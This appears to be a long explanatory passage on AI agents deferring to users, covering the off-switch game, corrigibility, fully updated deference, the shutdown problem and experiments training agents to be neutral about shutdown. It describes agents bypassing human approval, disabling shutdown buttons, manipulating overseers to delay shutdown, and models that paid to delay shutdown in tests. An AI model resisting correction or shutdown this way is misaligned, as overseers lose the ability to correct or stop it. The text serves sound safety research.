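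The fixed reward in CIGAsk has a related problem, because it is the same however serious the ambiguity is. A model trained this way might ask about the year as often for a table as for a tax return, although a mistake in the tax return would do much more harm. CIGAsk also rewards correct final answers, and designers could scale all these rewards by the harm a mistake would do, but they would then need to estimate that harm for every training example.

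### Approving a plan in advance

A person can also review several decisions together. Suppose Alice's trip involves ten decisions like the one about the second hotel, each of which she would veto one time in ten. Asking about any one of them gains 0.5 on average and takes 1 unit of her effort, so Rob shouldn't ask about them individually. But if he lists all ten in a plan that takes her 3 units of effort to review, her vetoes gain 5 on average, so he should show it to her.

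This works only if she can reject single items. If she has to accept or reject the whole plan, she will almost always accept it, because ten bookings with an average value of 40 are almost certain to be worth having as a group. Rob then learns almost nothing from her approval. The same is true if she approves the list without reading it, which becomes more tempting as the list gets longer.

A plan can also reveal mistakes that the agent would never have asked about, because it includes steps the agent feels certain about. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, a user who read that the agent was about to open a restricted file could have forbidden it, even though the agent saw no reason to ask. Designers should not let the agent decide whether a plan is worth showing, at least when the task involves serious risks, because the agent's estimate of the benefit will be lowest when it has overlooked something.

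Planning also seems to make agents ask more. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of organising GPT-5.2's work on the office tasks, and the agent asked most often when it had to write a plan first. Planning suits questions about goals, because in some tasks the answers lose their value early. It helps less with questions that arise only during the work, such as which of two files with the same name is the right one.

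### Choosing actions that can be undone

An agent can sometimes avoid a question by choosing an action that the person can reverse. Suppose Rob can book a refundable room, and Alice pays 2 units if she cancels. She will cancel if the hotel is worth less than −2 to her. If a question costs 1 unit, Rob's choices are worth the following:

| Choice | Hotel worth −40 to 60 | Hotel worth −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
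| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Book a non-refundable room | 10 | 40 |
| Ask first | 17 | 39.5 |
| Book a refundable room, which Alice checks in time | 17.2 | 40.3 |
| Book a refundable room, which she has an even chance of checking in time | 13.6 | 40.2 |

The refundable room is the best choice in both cases if Alice is sure to check the booking. It is especially useful in the second case, where the trouble of answering a question outweighs the benefit. If she may not notice the booking until it is too late, Rob should ask first in the first case, where she could easily dislike the hotel. If checking is as much trouble for her as answering a question, the refundable room is worth only 16.2 in the first case, and asking is again better. A higher price would also make refundable rooms a less attractive choice.

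Searching for the answer elsewhere is another harmless first step, and it often takes little effort. An assistant can look at Alice's past bookings before disturbing her. But the search only helps if the source records her preferences. When Wen and colleagues made questions vaguer, the research agents searched more widely and retrieved more new documents, yet their answers fitted the users' needs less well. The agents could not find out from the web which population or period the user had in mind.

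Agents may also misjudge what they can undo. Rob can cancel a room, but it can't take back an email or make someone forget a private file. Even if Rob cancels a booking, the last room at the hotel Alice would have preferred may be gone by then. An agent that relies on being able to undo its actions therefore needs to know which effects matter to its user, and this is part of what it was uncertain about.

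## Checking whether the agent will accept correction

According to the off-switch theorem, a robot that is unsure what a human wants never does worse by deferring to her. The theorem assumes that she approves exactly the actions that are good for her, that her answer reaches the robot intact, that the robot wants the information, and that it knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. It also assumes that the robot gives some probability to what she actually wants. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people modify it or turn it off. A designer who relies on uncertainty to make an agent corrigible has to check all these assumptions, because an agent that expects to do better by acting than by deferring has a reason to act before anyone can stop it.

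### Human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. We wouldn't want the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child has little idea when stopping would help.

They show how the two things trade off. Let π(U) be the probability that the human approves an action worth U to her. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

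Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how fast her probability of approval rises as the action gets better. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess, such as a veto of an action it expects to be good. The first term is what the robot gains by deferring because her decisions depend on what she wants. The second term is what it would lose by deferring if her decisions were random.

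Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the human's errors with the Boltzmann rule. The table uses Benavoli and colleagues' random-error model, which makes the calculations easier, and gives Δ for an action that the robot expects to be worth 10. If the human's typical error were 10, she would refuse an action that really was worth 10 about 16% of the time. If it were 20, she would refuse it about 31% of the time.

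| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | She makes no errors | Typical error of 10 | Typical error of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

When the figure is negative, the robot does better by acting without asking. A very uncertain robot still defers to someone who makes large errors, but modest errors are enough to stop a fairly confident one from deferring. If the robot expects the action to be worth exactly 0, the second term is zero, so the robot gains by deferring to anyone who does better than chance.

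Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matches what its evidence supports, so a robot can be too uncertain. If a robot's evidence justifies a σ of 5 but its designer has set it to 20, the robot will defer to a person whose typical error is 10. It will expect to gain 3.2 by deferring but will lose 1.3 on average. The loss is greater when the robot has many actions to choose from, because a robot that discounts its evidence will often propose the wrong one. A designer might still accept some loss to guard against the robot being less well informed than it seems.

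People can err by refusing good actions or by approving bad ones, and these errors affect deference differently. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal distributions and the Boltzmann rule. They represent an error-prone human as a perfectly rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her, which Benavoli and colleagues find counterintuitive, though it gives the right arithmetic. Suppose the action is good with probability p, and is then worth G on average. Otherwise it does harm L on average. If she approves good actions with probability r₊ and refuses bad ones with probability r₋, deferring is worth

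p · r₊ · G − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · L

Acting at once is better than deferring when

p · (1 − r₊) · G > (1 − p) · r₋ · L

which means that her mistaken refusals lose more than her correct refusals save. In the second hotel example, where Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, pG is 40.5 and (1 − p)L is 0.5. Even if Alice refuses every bad hotel, Rob will stop asking once she also refuses more than about 1.2% of the good ones. If she never refuses a good hotel, asking can't be worse than booking at once, however many bad hotels she lets through. The agent's reason to bypass people therefore comes from their needless refusals, and careless approvals only make asking less useful.

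### Learning from choices before deciding

The 2017 model simply gives the robot its beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues have it learn them, by treating the problem as a *signalling game*, in which a player with private information sends a message to one without it. The human's message is a set of her past choices, as in the risotto example. The robot estimates her utilities from them, then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. It can make the change, leave things alone or ask her. The results depend on both players:

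| | Robot is certain of her utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no errors | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| She makes errors | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty outweighs her errors |

Any penalty for sending a message breaks the tie in the first cell. A robot that is certain of a person's preferences will then never defer to her, even if she makes no errors. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their off switch not to penalise the robot for contacting them.

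They also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom sent 30 somewhat erratic choices, and compared four ways for the robot to estimate the person's utilities. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The other three represented their uncertainty in different ways, and all sometimes deferred. All four had the same data, but the robot that never deferred acted as if it were certain because it didn't keep track of its uncertainty.

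### Misheard and misleading answers

Neth considers what happens when Alice knows what she wants but her answer may mislead Rob. Suppose there is a chance e that a bad connection turns her yes into a no, or her no into a yes. In the second hotel example, deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring when e exceeds about 1.2%. For the first hotel, worth between −40 and 60, the same calculation gives deferring a value of 18 − 26e. Booking that hotel at once is worth only 10, so Rob defers unless e exceeds about 31%.

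| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Chance that she would dislike it | Gain from a reliable answer | Error rate at which he stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is a case where Rob won't defer, because we can always suppose that Rob is more confident. An agent that is very unsure will defer even if errors are frequent, but once it is nearly certain, even rare errors can be enough to stop it from deferring.

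Repeating the question can help when the errors are independent. Rob could ask Alice to confirm every refusal and cancel only if he hears two. If e is 2%, he would mishear both approvals only 0.04% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 40.46, which is again better than booking. Asking again won't help if the error is in what Alice says. Neth's examples include people who lie about their preferences or deceive themselves, and they may well give the same misleading answer twice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in an assistance game gains nothing by sending a dishonest message, since the robot is trying to help her. But a traveller may falsely tell her assistant that she is happy with a cheap hotel because she thinks her employer will read the conversation.

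The theorem about the value of information still holds when answers are noisy, so Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer if he could then choose for himself. But with e at 2%, he would book the hotel even if she said no, because he would still estimate its average value at 2.8. His willingness to listen therefore doesn't help her. If he defers, he must also obey her answer, and obeying is worth 39.7, compared with 40 for booking.

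If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice should not mind, because she gains a little on average when he overrides a no that was probably a mistake. But if he is wrong and the hotel is really worth between −40 and 60 to her, deferring would be worth about 17.5 to her, while booking at once, as he does, is worth only 10. The off-switch game was meant to protect people from a badly specified reward function, and Neth objects that this protection depends on a well-specified prior, which is presumably just as hard to write. He adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI were confident that people would accept this, and slightly doubted that their answers were reliable, it would go ahead without asking.

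Neth argues that an agent designed to ignore the possibility of misleading answers would be bad at any task that requires understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, so people would be unlikely to use it for anything important. He also argues against dismissing failures as rare, because misleading signals are common and a single failure could be irreversible.

### Agents that would rather not know

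An agent may also avoid information because of how it makes decisions. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

Suppose Rob thinks a hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice. She would approve it 64% of the time if she would like it and 16% of the time if she wouldn't. Asking her leads to a good booking with probability 0.32, a bad one with probability 0.08 and no booking otherwise. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser values this at 2.4 and asks. A risk-weighted Rob values it at

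−10 + 0.92² × 10 + 0.32² × 10 ≈ −0.5

The cautious Rob would rather do nothing, which is worth 0, because asking might lead to a bad booking. Neth is right that such an agent need not defer, but this failure is fairly harmless, since nothing gets booked. Booking at once is worth −5 to Rob, so he has more reason than an ordinary agent to ask first.

Agents with imprecise probabilities can fail more dangerously. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, so booking at once is worth 1. Rob thinks Alice's answer has between a 50% and a 90% chance of being right, and he judges each option by the least favourable figure in that range. If she says no, the least favourable figure for booking is 90%, so he won't book. Before he asks, the least favourable figure for asking is 50%, so following her answer would mean giving up half of his bookings for no reason. Asking is then worth only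 0.5, less than booking at once, so he books without asking. An agent that used the middle of the range, 70%, would value asking at 2.3 and so would ask.

An agent's doubts about its own reasoning can have the same effect. Neth notes that exact updating by Bayes' rule, which Good's theorem assumes, is computationally intractable in general, and that an agent that knows it is a physical machine should expect occasional faults. In the second hotel example, suppose there is a 2% chance that Rob's software will draw the opposite conclusion from a clearly heard answer. Listening and then deciding is then worth 39.7, less than booking now, so Rob would prefer not to hear the answer.

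A designer can fix this last case by having Alice's refusal cancel the booking directly, without passing through Rob's reasoning. A fault in his updating then can't reverse the cancellation, and deferring is worth 40.5 again. This doesn't solve the problem of misleading answers, because Rob would still expect to lose by obeying a mistaken refusal.

Designers could also avoid unusual decision rules, but Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and ambiguity and may want their agents to be too. He shows that failures are possible but doesn't estimate how often they would happen. He also grants that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a decision rule of this kind.

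### Private information on both sides

An assistant that knew exactly what a person wanted could still need an off switch, because the person might know a fact about the situation that the assistant had missed. It is also common for the assistant to know something the person doesn't, but the original off-switch game leaves this out. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each player see only part of the situation, and find that an assistant can then have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

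In their main example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has written code that suits one of the two versions, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
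| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She should then approve on version 2.0, where the average payoff is 2, and refuse on version 1.0, where it is −1. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can now infer from the question that the code is modern, and she approves it only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

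Because the assistant acts alone in one case, she can infer from its question that it is in the other. It could also tell her which kind of code it has written and ask every time. She would then approve the two matching combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to hers. The second condition covers the original off-switch game. However, if she can tell the assistant everything she has observed, it never needs to defer.

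Between these extremes, giving people more information can backfire. In a variant, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is of type A or B:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the woman can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A at once and ask only about type B, which is worth 4/3. Always asking would then be worth 7/6, because she could also approve on version 1.1. The assistant therefore defers less when she knows more. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the assistant defers less when it knows less itself, or when it gains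 a limited ability to send messages.

The assistant may defer less to a better-informed person even when she ignores what its questions imply, so the players' elaborate coordination is not the only possible cause. More information can also make such a person's joint decisions with the assistant worse. An assistant that could choose what to show her might then have a reason to show her less.

Garber and colleagues argue that these plans can still be a concern, even though they all maximise the payoff the two players share, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. The woman might mind a crashed computer more than a payoff of −5 reflects, or might want to make the decision herself. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their examples give designers a reason to have an agent explain what it knows when it asks for approval, and to let it explain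 fully, since a limited message can make matters worse.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

An agent can be uncertain about many things and still give no probability to the truth, like the coffee robot whose model left out calories. Suppose Rob's designers allow for Alice's views on price, location and comfort. However he weighs these, he estimates that the hotel is worth between 10 and 90 to her, with an average of 50. But nobody thought to include allergies, and Alice is allergic to the feather bedding, so the hotel is actually worth −30 to her.

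Despite his uncertainty, Rob has no reason to ask, because he sees no chance that the hotel is bad. If he thinks there is a 1% chance of mishearing her, deferring is worth 49.5 and booking is worth 50. Her refusal would not change his mind either, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. He will attribute every refusal to the connection, however often she repeats it.

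Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examines this kind of failure in the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In its scenarios, a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes a system's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The command was supposed to protect people from such errors, but the system interprets it using the same faulty model. Carey argues for systems that would obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, so that people need not rely on the whole prior being right.

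A designer can reduce the danger by reserving some probability for reasons that nobody has listed. If Rob gives a 5% chance to some unknown problem that would make the hotel worth −30, booking is worth 46 and deferring is worth 47.5 − 49e. He will then ask as long as the error rate e is below about 3%. The designer must guess how likely such problems are and how bad they would be. Rob must also treat a refusal as evidence of an unknown problem, or he will still explain it away.

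### Fully updated deference

So far, Alice's answer has been Rob's only way of learning more about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation of their model. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide. In the first hotel example, Rob could block cancellations and read Alice's old hotel reviews. If the reviews showed exactly what the booking was worth to her, this plan would be worth 18, the same as deferring to her if her answers were always right. If her answers were wrong 5% of the time, deferring would be worth only 16.7, and Rob would prefer to block cancellations and read the reviews.

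Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, develops this into a general objection. It starts with the case for deference. Suppose an AI thinks that one of several utility functions is the right one, and that people will act roughly in line with whichever it is. It begins to pursue one of them and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that it had the wrong one. Say two candidates remain, equally likely, and the AI's options have these invented values under the correct one:

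| What the AI does | Value |
|---|---|
| Pursues a compromise between the two candidates | 4 |
| Shuts down and leaves people to pursue what they want | 7 |
| Avoids shutdown, studies people until it knows which candidate is right, then pursues that one | 10 |

If the AI could choose only between the first two options, it would accept shutdown, even though people are less capable than it is. (Even then, it might not defer if a compromise between the candidates works well. If the candidates were paperclips and staples, a universe filled with half of each would probably be better than anything people would do.) The third option removes its reason to accept shutdown. The AI needn't be sure its studies will succeed. Even if it would get 0 by settling on the wrong candidate, it should avoid shutdown if it thinks it has more than a 70% chance of identifying the right one.

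An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist correction now, while it is still uncertain, to benefit from what it will learn later. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI with an uncertain objective will behave much as if its objective were fixed at whatever it would end up with after seeing all the evidence. It would also resist changes to its prior, since a different prior would lead to a different final objective.

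One attempted solution, making the AI believe that it can't learn which candidate is right, also removes its reason to defer to people. It defers only because it thinks their actions depend on the right candidate, and in that case it can learn by watching them. Any doubt that it can never resolve also averages out into a fixed utility function, as with the two types of traveller.

### Is it harmful to stop deferring?

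If the AI learns correctly, it may not matter that it stops deferring. An assistant that no longer asks Alice about hotels because it has learned exactly what she likes is a good assistant. Arbital accepts this, saying that if we could write a prior that reliably led to our real values, we could let the AI improve itself as fast as it wanted. Telling the AI that the world is fragile and that it will understand more later would even make it cautious while it learns.

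The objection is therefore about misspecified priors. Nobody knows how to write a prior that avoids this problem, and the impossibility results on inferring preferences from behaviour suggest why it is hard. With a bad prior, an agent can study people indefinitely and still become confident of the wrong objective. It stops deferring once it has nothing left to learn, even if what it learned is false. Uncertainty gives people time to notice and correct a mistake, but the agent may stop accepting correction before they have done so.

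How much time people have depends on what the agent can learn without them. A travel assistant that sees only Alice's bookings has to keep asking her what she wants, especially if her tastes change from year to year. An AI that could predict her choices from her messages, or from data on millions of similar people, could stop asking much sooner. It would still have a reason to keep watching her if her tastes change, but it could do that without letting her switch it off.

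Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful about corrigibility, but his argument doesn't depend on the agent remaining uncertain about what people want. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that an agent serving a person's current preferences will be corrigible if she wants it to be, and that she will want this because she wants to stay informed and in control. The agent could be wrong about many of her other preferences and still know that she doesn't want to be deceived or overruled. He expects this approach to tolerate some initial error, because a roughly corrigible agent would help people find and fix its remaining faults.

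An agent of this kind could keep deferring after it had learned everything else. Suppose Rob is certain that a hotel is worth 40 to Alice and that being asked is worth another 2. He will ask her as long as the chance that she mistakenly refuses is below 5%. But he has to learn that she values being asked, just as he learns her other preferences, so a prior that leaves this preference out would bring back Carey's problem. He also has to give it enough weight. If he were certain that a larger plan was worth 4,000 to her and that being asked was still worth 2, he would go ahead without asking once the chance of a mistaken refusal passed 0.05%.

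## Making shutdown acceptable without relying on uncertainty

Because an uncertain agent may stop deferring once it has learned enough, some researchers look for designs that would let people switch an agent off even when it is certain of the wrong objective. The *shutdown problem*, as Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of it, is to design an agent that

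1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently

The second requirement rules out both an agent that hides the button from its owner and one that misbehaves to make her press it. Thorstad would drop the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to cause a disaster should encourage people to stop it.

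*The Shutdown Problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that denying agents the means to resist shutdown would be difficult and would make them less useful, because much of their usefulness comes from tools such as web browsers and robot limbs. The other option is to shape their motives. Some language models have already resisted shutdown in artificial tests, although Thorstad thinks this evidence is too narrow to show that future models would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

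### Why an ordinary agent cares about the button

Suppose Rob expects a result worth 5 if nobody presses his shutdown button and 2 if somebody does. If p is the probability that somebody presses it, his expected utility is

2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p

If he leaves the button alone, p is 0.5 and he expects 3.5. If he disconnects it, p falls to 0.1 and he expects 4.7, so he disconnects it. If the two values were swapped, he would press the button himself. He has a reason to interfere unless the values are exactly equal.

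Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024. His first theorem shows that an agent able to affect the chance of shutdown will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it likes higher chances of better results, and that it cares about what happens next but not about whether it has tampered with the button. Benavoli and colleagues summarise his further result that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. A good travel assistant notices a difference of one euro, so even if shutdown and continued work were equally good today, a slightly cheaper fare would break the tie.

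Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would like to eat whatever it has found on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise want to keep working in general but want to stop if asked. It might want to stop because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. In the second case, it would not be indifferent to tampering with the button after a request, so the theorem would not apply.

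This is a fair objection to using the theorem as proof that advanced agents will resist shutdown. It helps a designer less, because someone still has to train the agent to care about such requests. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that this is difficult because an aversion to resisting shutdown depends on complicated human judgments. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards, and nobody can yet reliably check which lesson it learned. Thornley wants a simpler property as a backstop in case this training fails, not as a replacement for it.

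### Ranking only lives of equal length

The theorems about shutdown assume complete preferences, and Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. He calls a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown, a *trajectory*. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition he calls POST ("Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories"). If two trajectories differ in length, no improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so lacking a preference means choosing at random.

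Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside simple test environments it never chooses between definite lengths of time before shutdown. If it resists, people may still manage to shut it down early, and if it complies, they may change their minds about shutting it down. Both options leave every length possible and only change the odds. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise this, whatever it saw, so it would not be competent.

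Next, Thornley expects that any competent agent with no preference between some results will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose an ice-cream shop gives you a free cone, a spinning wheel picks the flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours on it. If the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, you should keep your dollar. A POST agent has no preference between long and short lives, so it will not give anything up to make a long one more likely. Thornley calls this *neutrality*.

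His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and works for either one step or two. Resisting shutdown uses up resources that would have made one paperclip, but it greatly improves the agent's chance of reaching the second step.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it works for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it works for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of two steps | 10% | 90% |
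| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the agent runs for one step or two, so the agent allows it. The argument works for almost any goal, including a bad one, as long as resisting uses up resources the agent could have put toward that goal.

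This reasoning resembles a well-known fallacy. Suppose a man offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. Paying may still be worth it, because it makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley answers that the car owner prefers an intact windscreen without the $10 to a smashed one with it, whereas the agent has no such preference between a long life with two paperclips and a short life with one. The argument therefore isn't a fallacy for the agent, but it does ignore how the agent's choice changes the probability of each outcome, which people would often want an agent to consider.

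### When a neutral agent might still resist

Neutrality alone does not tell the agent how to invest. Suppose Rob can earn Alice $1 now, or prepare a deal that will earn her $3 if he is still running at the next step. The first option is better for the short life and the second for the long one. Thornley adds further conditions, which lead to a fuller rule. Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of option X if the agent works for l steps. The agent chooses X over Y when

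Σ<sub>l</sub> u(X | l) > Σ<sub>l</sub> u(Y | l)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths. If a dollar counts equally in both lives, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so Rob invests. The probabilities of the two lengths don't appear in the formula, so he would also invest if he had a 99% chance of shutdown before the deal paid off, when investing would earn Alice only three cents on average. A designer could train him to give less weight to longer lives, but that weight would not change with the odds.

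The fuller rule can also favour resistance. In a variant of the paperclip example, an agent that resists and survives takes its survival as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If that led the agent to expect 11 paperclips, it would prefer the feeble attempt, which in his example raises the chance of a second step only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects such effects to fade as the agent learns how powerful it is. This is reassuring if resistance takes effort, but an agent that could disable its switch with one simple command would not need to make a feeble attempt.

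An agent might also block shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the only off button. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut it down. The agent might also create other agents to help it. Exact copies would be neutral too, but a reply to a reader, published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, concedes that POST by itself guarantees nothing about such helpers. A neutral agent would create them whenever they helped enough at every trajectory length. It would not use extra resources to do so secretly, so people might notice in time.

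### Training agents to be neutral

Researchers train for POST by giving an agent the same task many times and reducing its reward if it keeps choosing the same length. In Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i is

λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as it has now, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest total coin value it could collect at that length. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory as rewarding as the best long one. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long trajectory and 1.11 for a short one.

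An agent that remembered its choices could alternate between lengths, so the researchers hide its past choices from it. It then does best by choosing each length with equal probability. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that every optimal policy under this reward chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested the method on simple agents that moved around a grid. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks, with 976 training grids and 200 new test grids. In one grid, the agent has two steps before shutdown and can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button that delays shutdown by one step, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. Cullen and colleagues scored *usefulness* as the share of the available coins the agent collected, given the number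 of steps it chose to have before shutdown. They scored *neutrality* as the entropy of that choice, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks evenly between two.

| Learning algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

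The higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that choosing at random stops the agents from memorising the training grids.

An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models trained on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. The researchers then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. One kept the training format but used new kinds of task. The other used a kind of choice the models had not seen in training. As in the paperclip example, delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every trajectory length.

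| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The models therefore learned more than to choose lengths at random, which would have moved the probability of paying towards 50%. But Thornley's theory requires that a neutral agent never pay. The last row looks close to that only because it counts each model's most likely answer. Language models usually sample their answers, and a model that pays 30% of the time has a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities.

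Further tests suggest that Llama learned a cruder rule than Qwen. A neutral agent should delay shutdown when doing so improves its score at every length. Qwen usually did in these tests, Llama less often. In an earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues, a smaller Llama model could gain time by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. All these tasks were far simpler than the work people give to agents, and Cullen and colleagues plan to use more realistic ones.

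### What neutrality gives up

The usefulness score measures performance only relative to the length the agent chose, so it omits what the agent loses by sometimes choosing the less rewarding length. In the grid with two coins, an agent that picks each length half the time collects 3 on average, while one that always presses the button collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit and calls it a "safety tax", worth accepting only if agents would otherwise be likely to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

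Agents in the wider world would not toss a coin in this way if Thornley is right that their options always leave every length of operation possible, but they would still ignore the benefit of staying in operation. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot has no reason of its own to spend a minute charging. Its designer could make charging part of the task, but would have to do the same for every other kind of upkeep.

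Some writers also expect a capable agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, to avoid the losing trades that such gaps allow. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid those trades by making a plan and sticking to it. A designer only needs to know that an agent can do this, even if some philosophers think it irrational to let past choices matter in this way. The gaps should also matter little in practice, because the fuller rule ranks any two options that leave the same lengths possible.

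Later training may threaten neutrality more than clever trades do. If an agent can always tell what situation it is in, some deterministic policy will earn the maximum reward, so ordinary training need not preserve random choice. The experiments measured neutrality right after the special training, so they don't show whether it would survive further training for performance.

### Putting obedience first

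Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences complete but give obedience absolute priority. They describe each option by whether the agent shuts down and how well it does its task. They require that the agent never block a shutdown its user has ordered, never shut down when she wants it to continue, and rank tasks in the same order whether or not it shuts down. The last requirement means that an option's utility is the sum of one part for shutdown and one for the task.

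Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent can meet all three requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. Obeying must earn a bonus, γ (gamma), larger than anything the agent could gain on the task by disobeying. An agent may not learn this from examples of what people prefer. If the examples don't record what the user ordered, the agent will learn whichever preference is more common, and will always favour shutdown or always oppose it. They therefore suggest building the bonus in and letting the agent learn only the value of the task.

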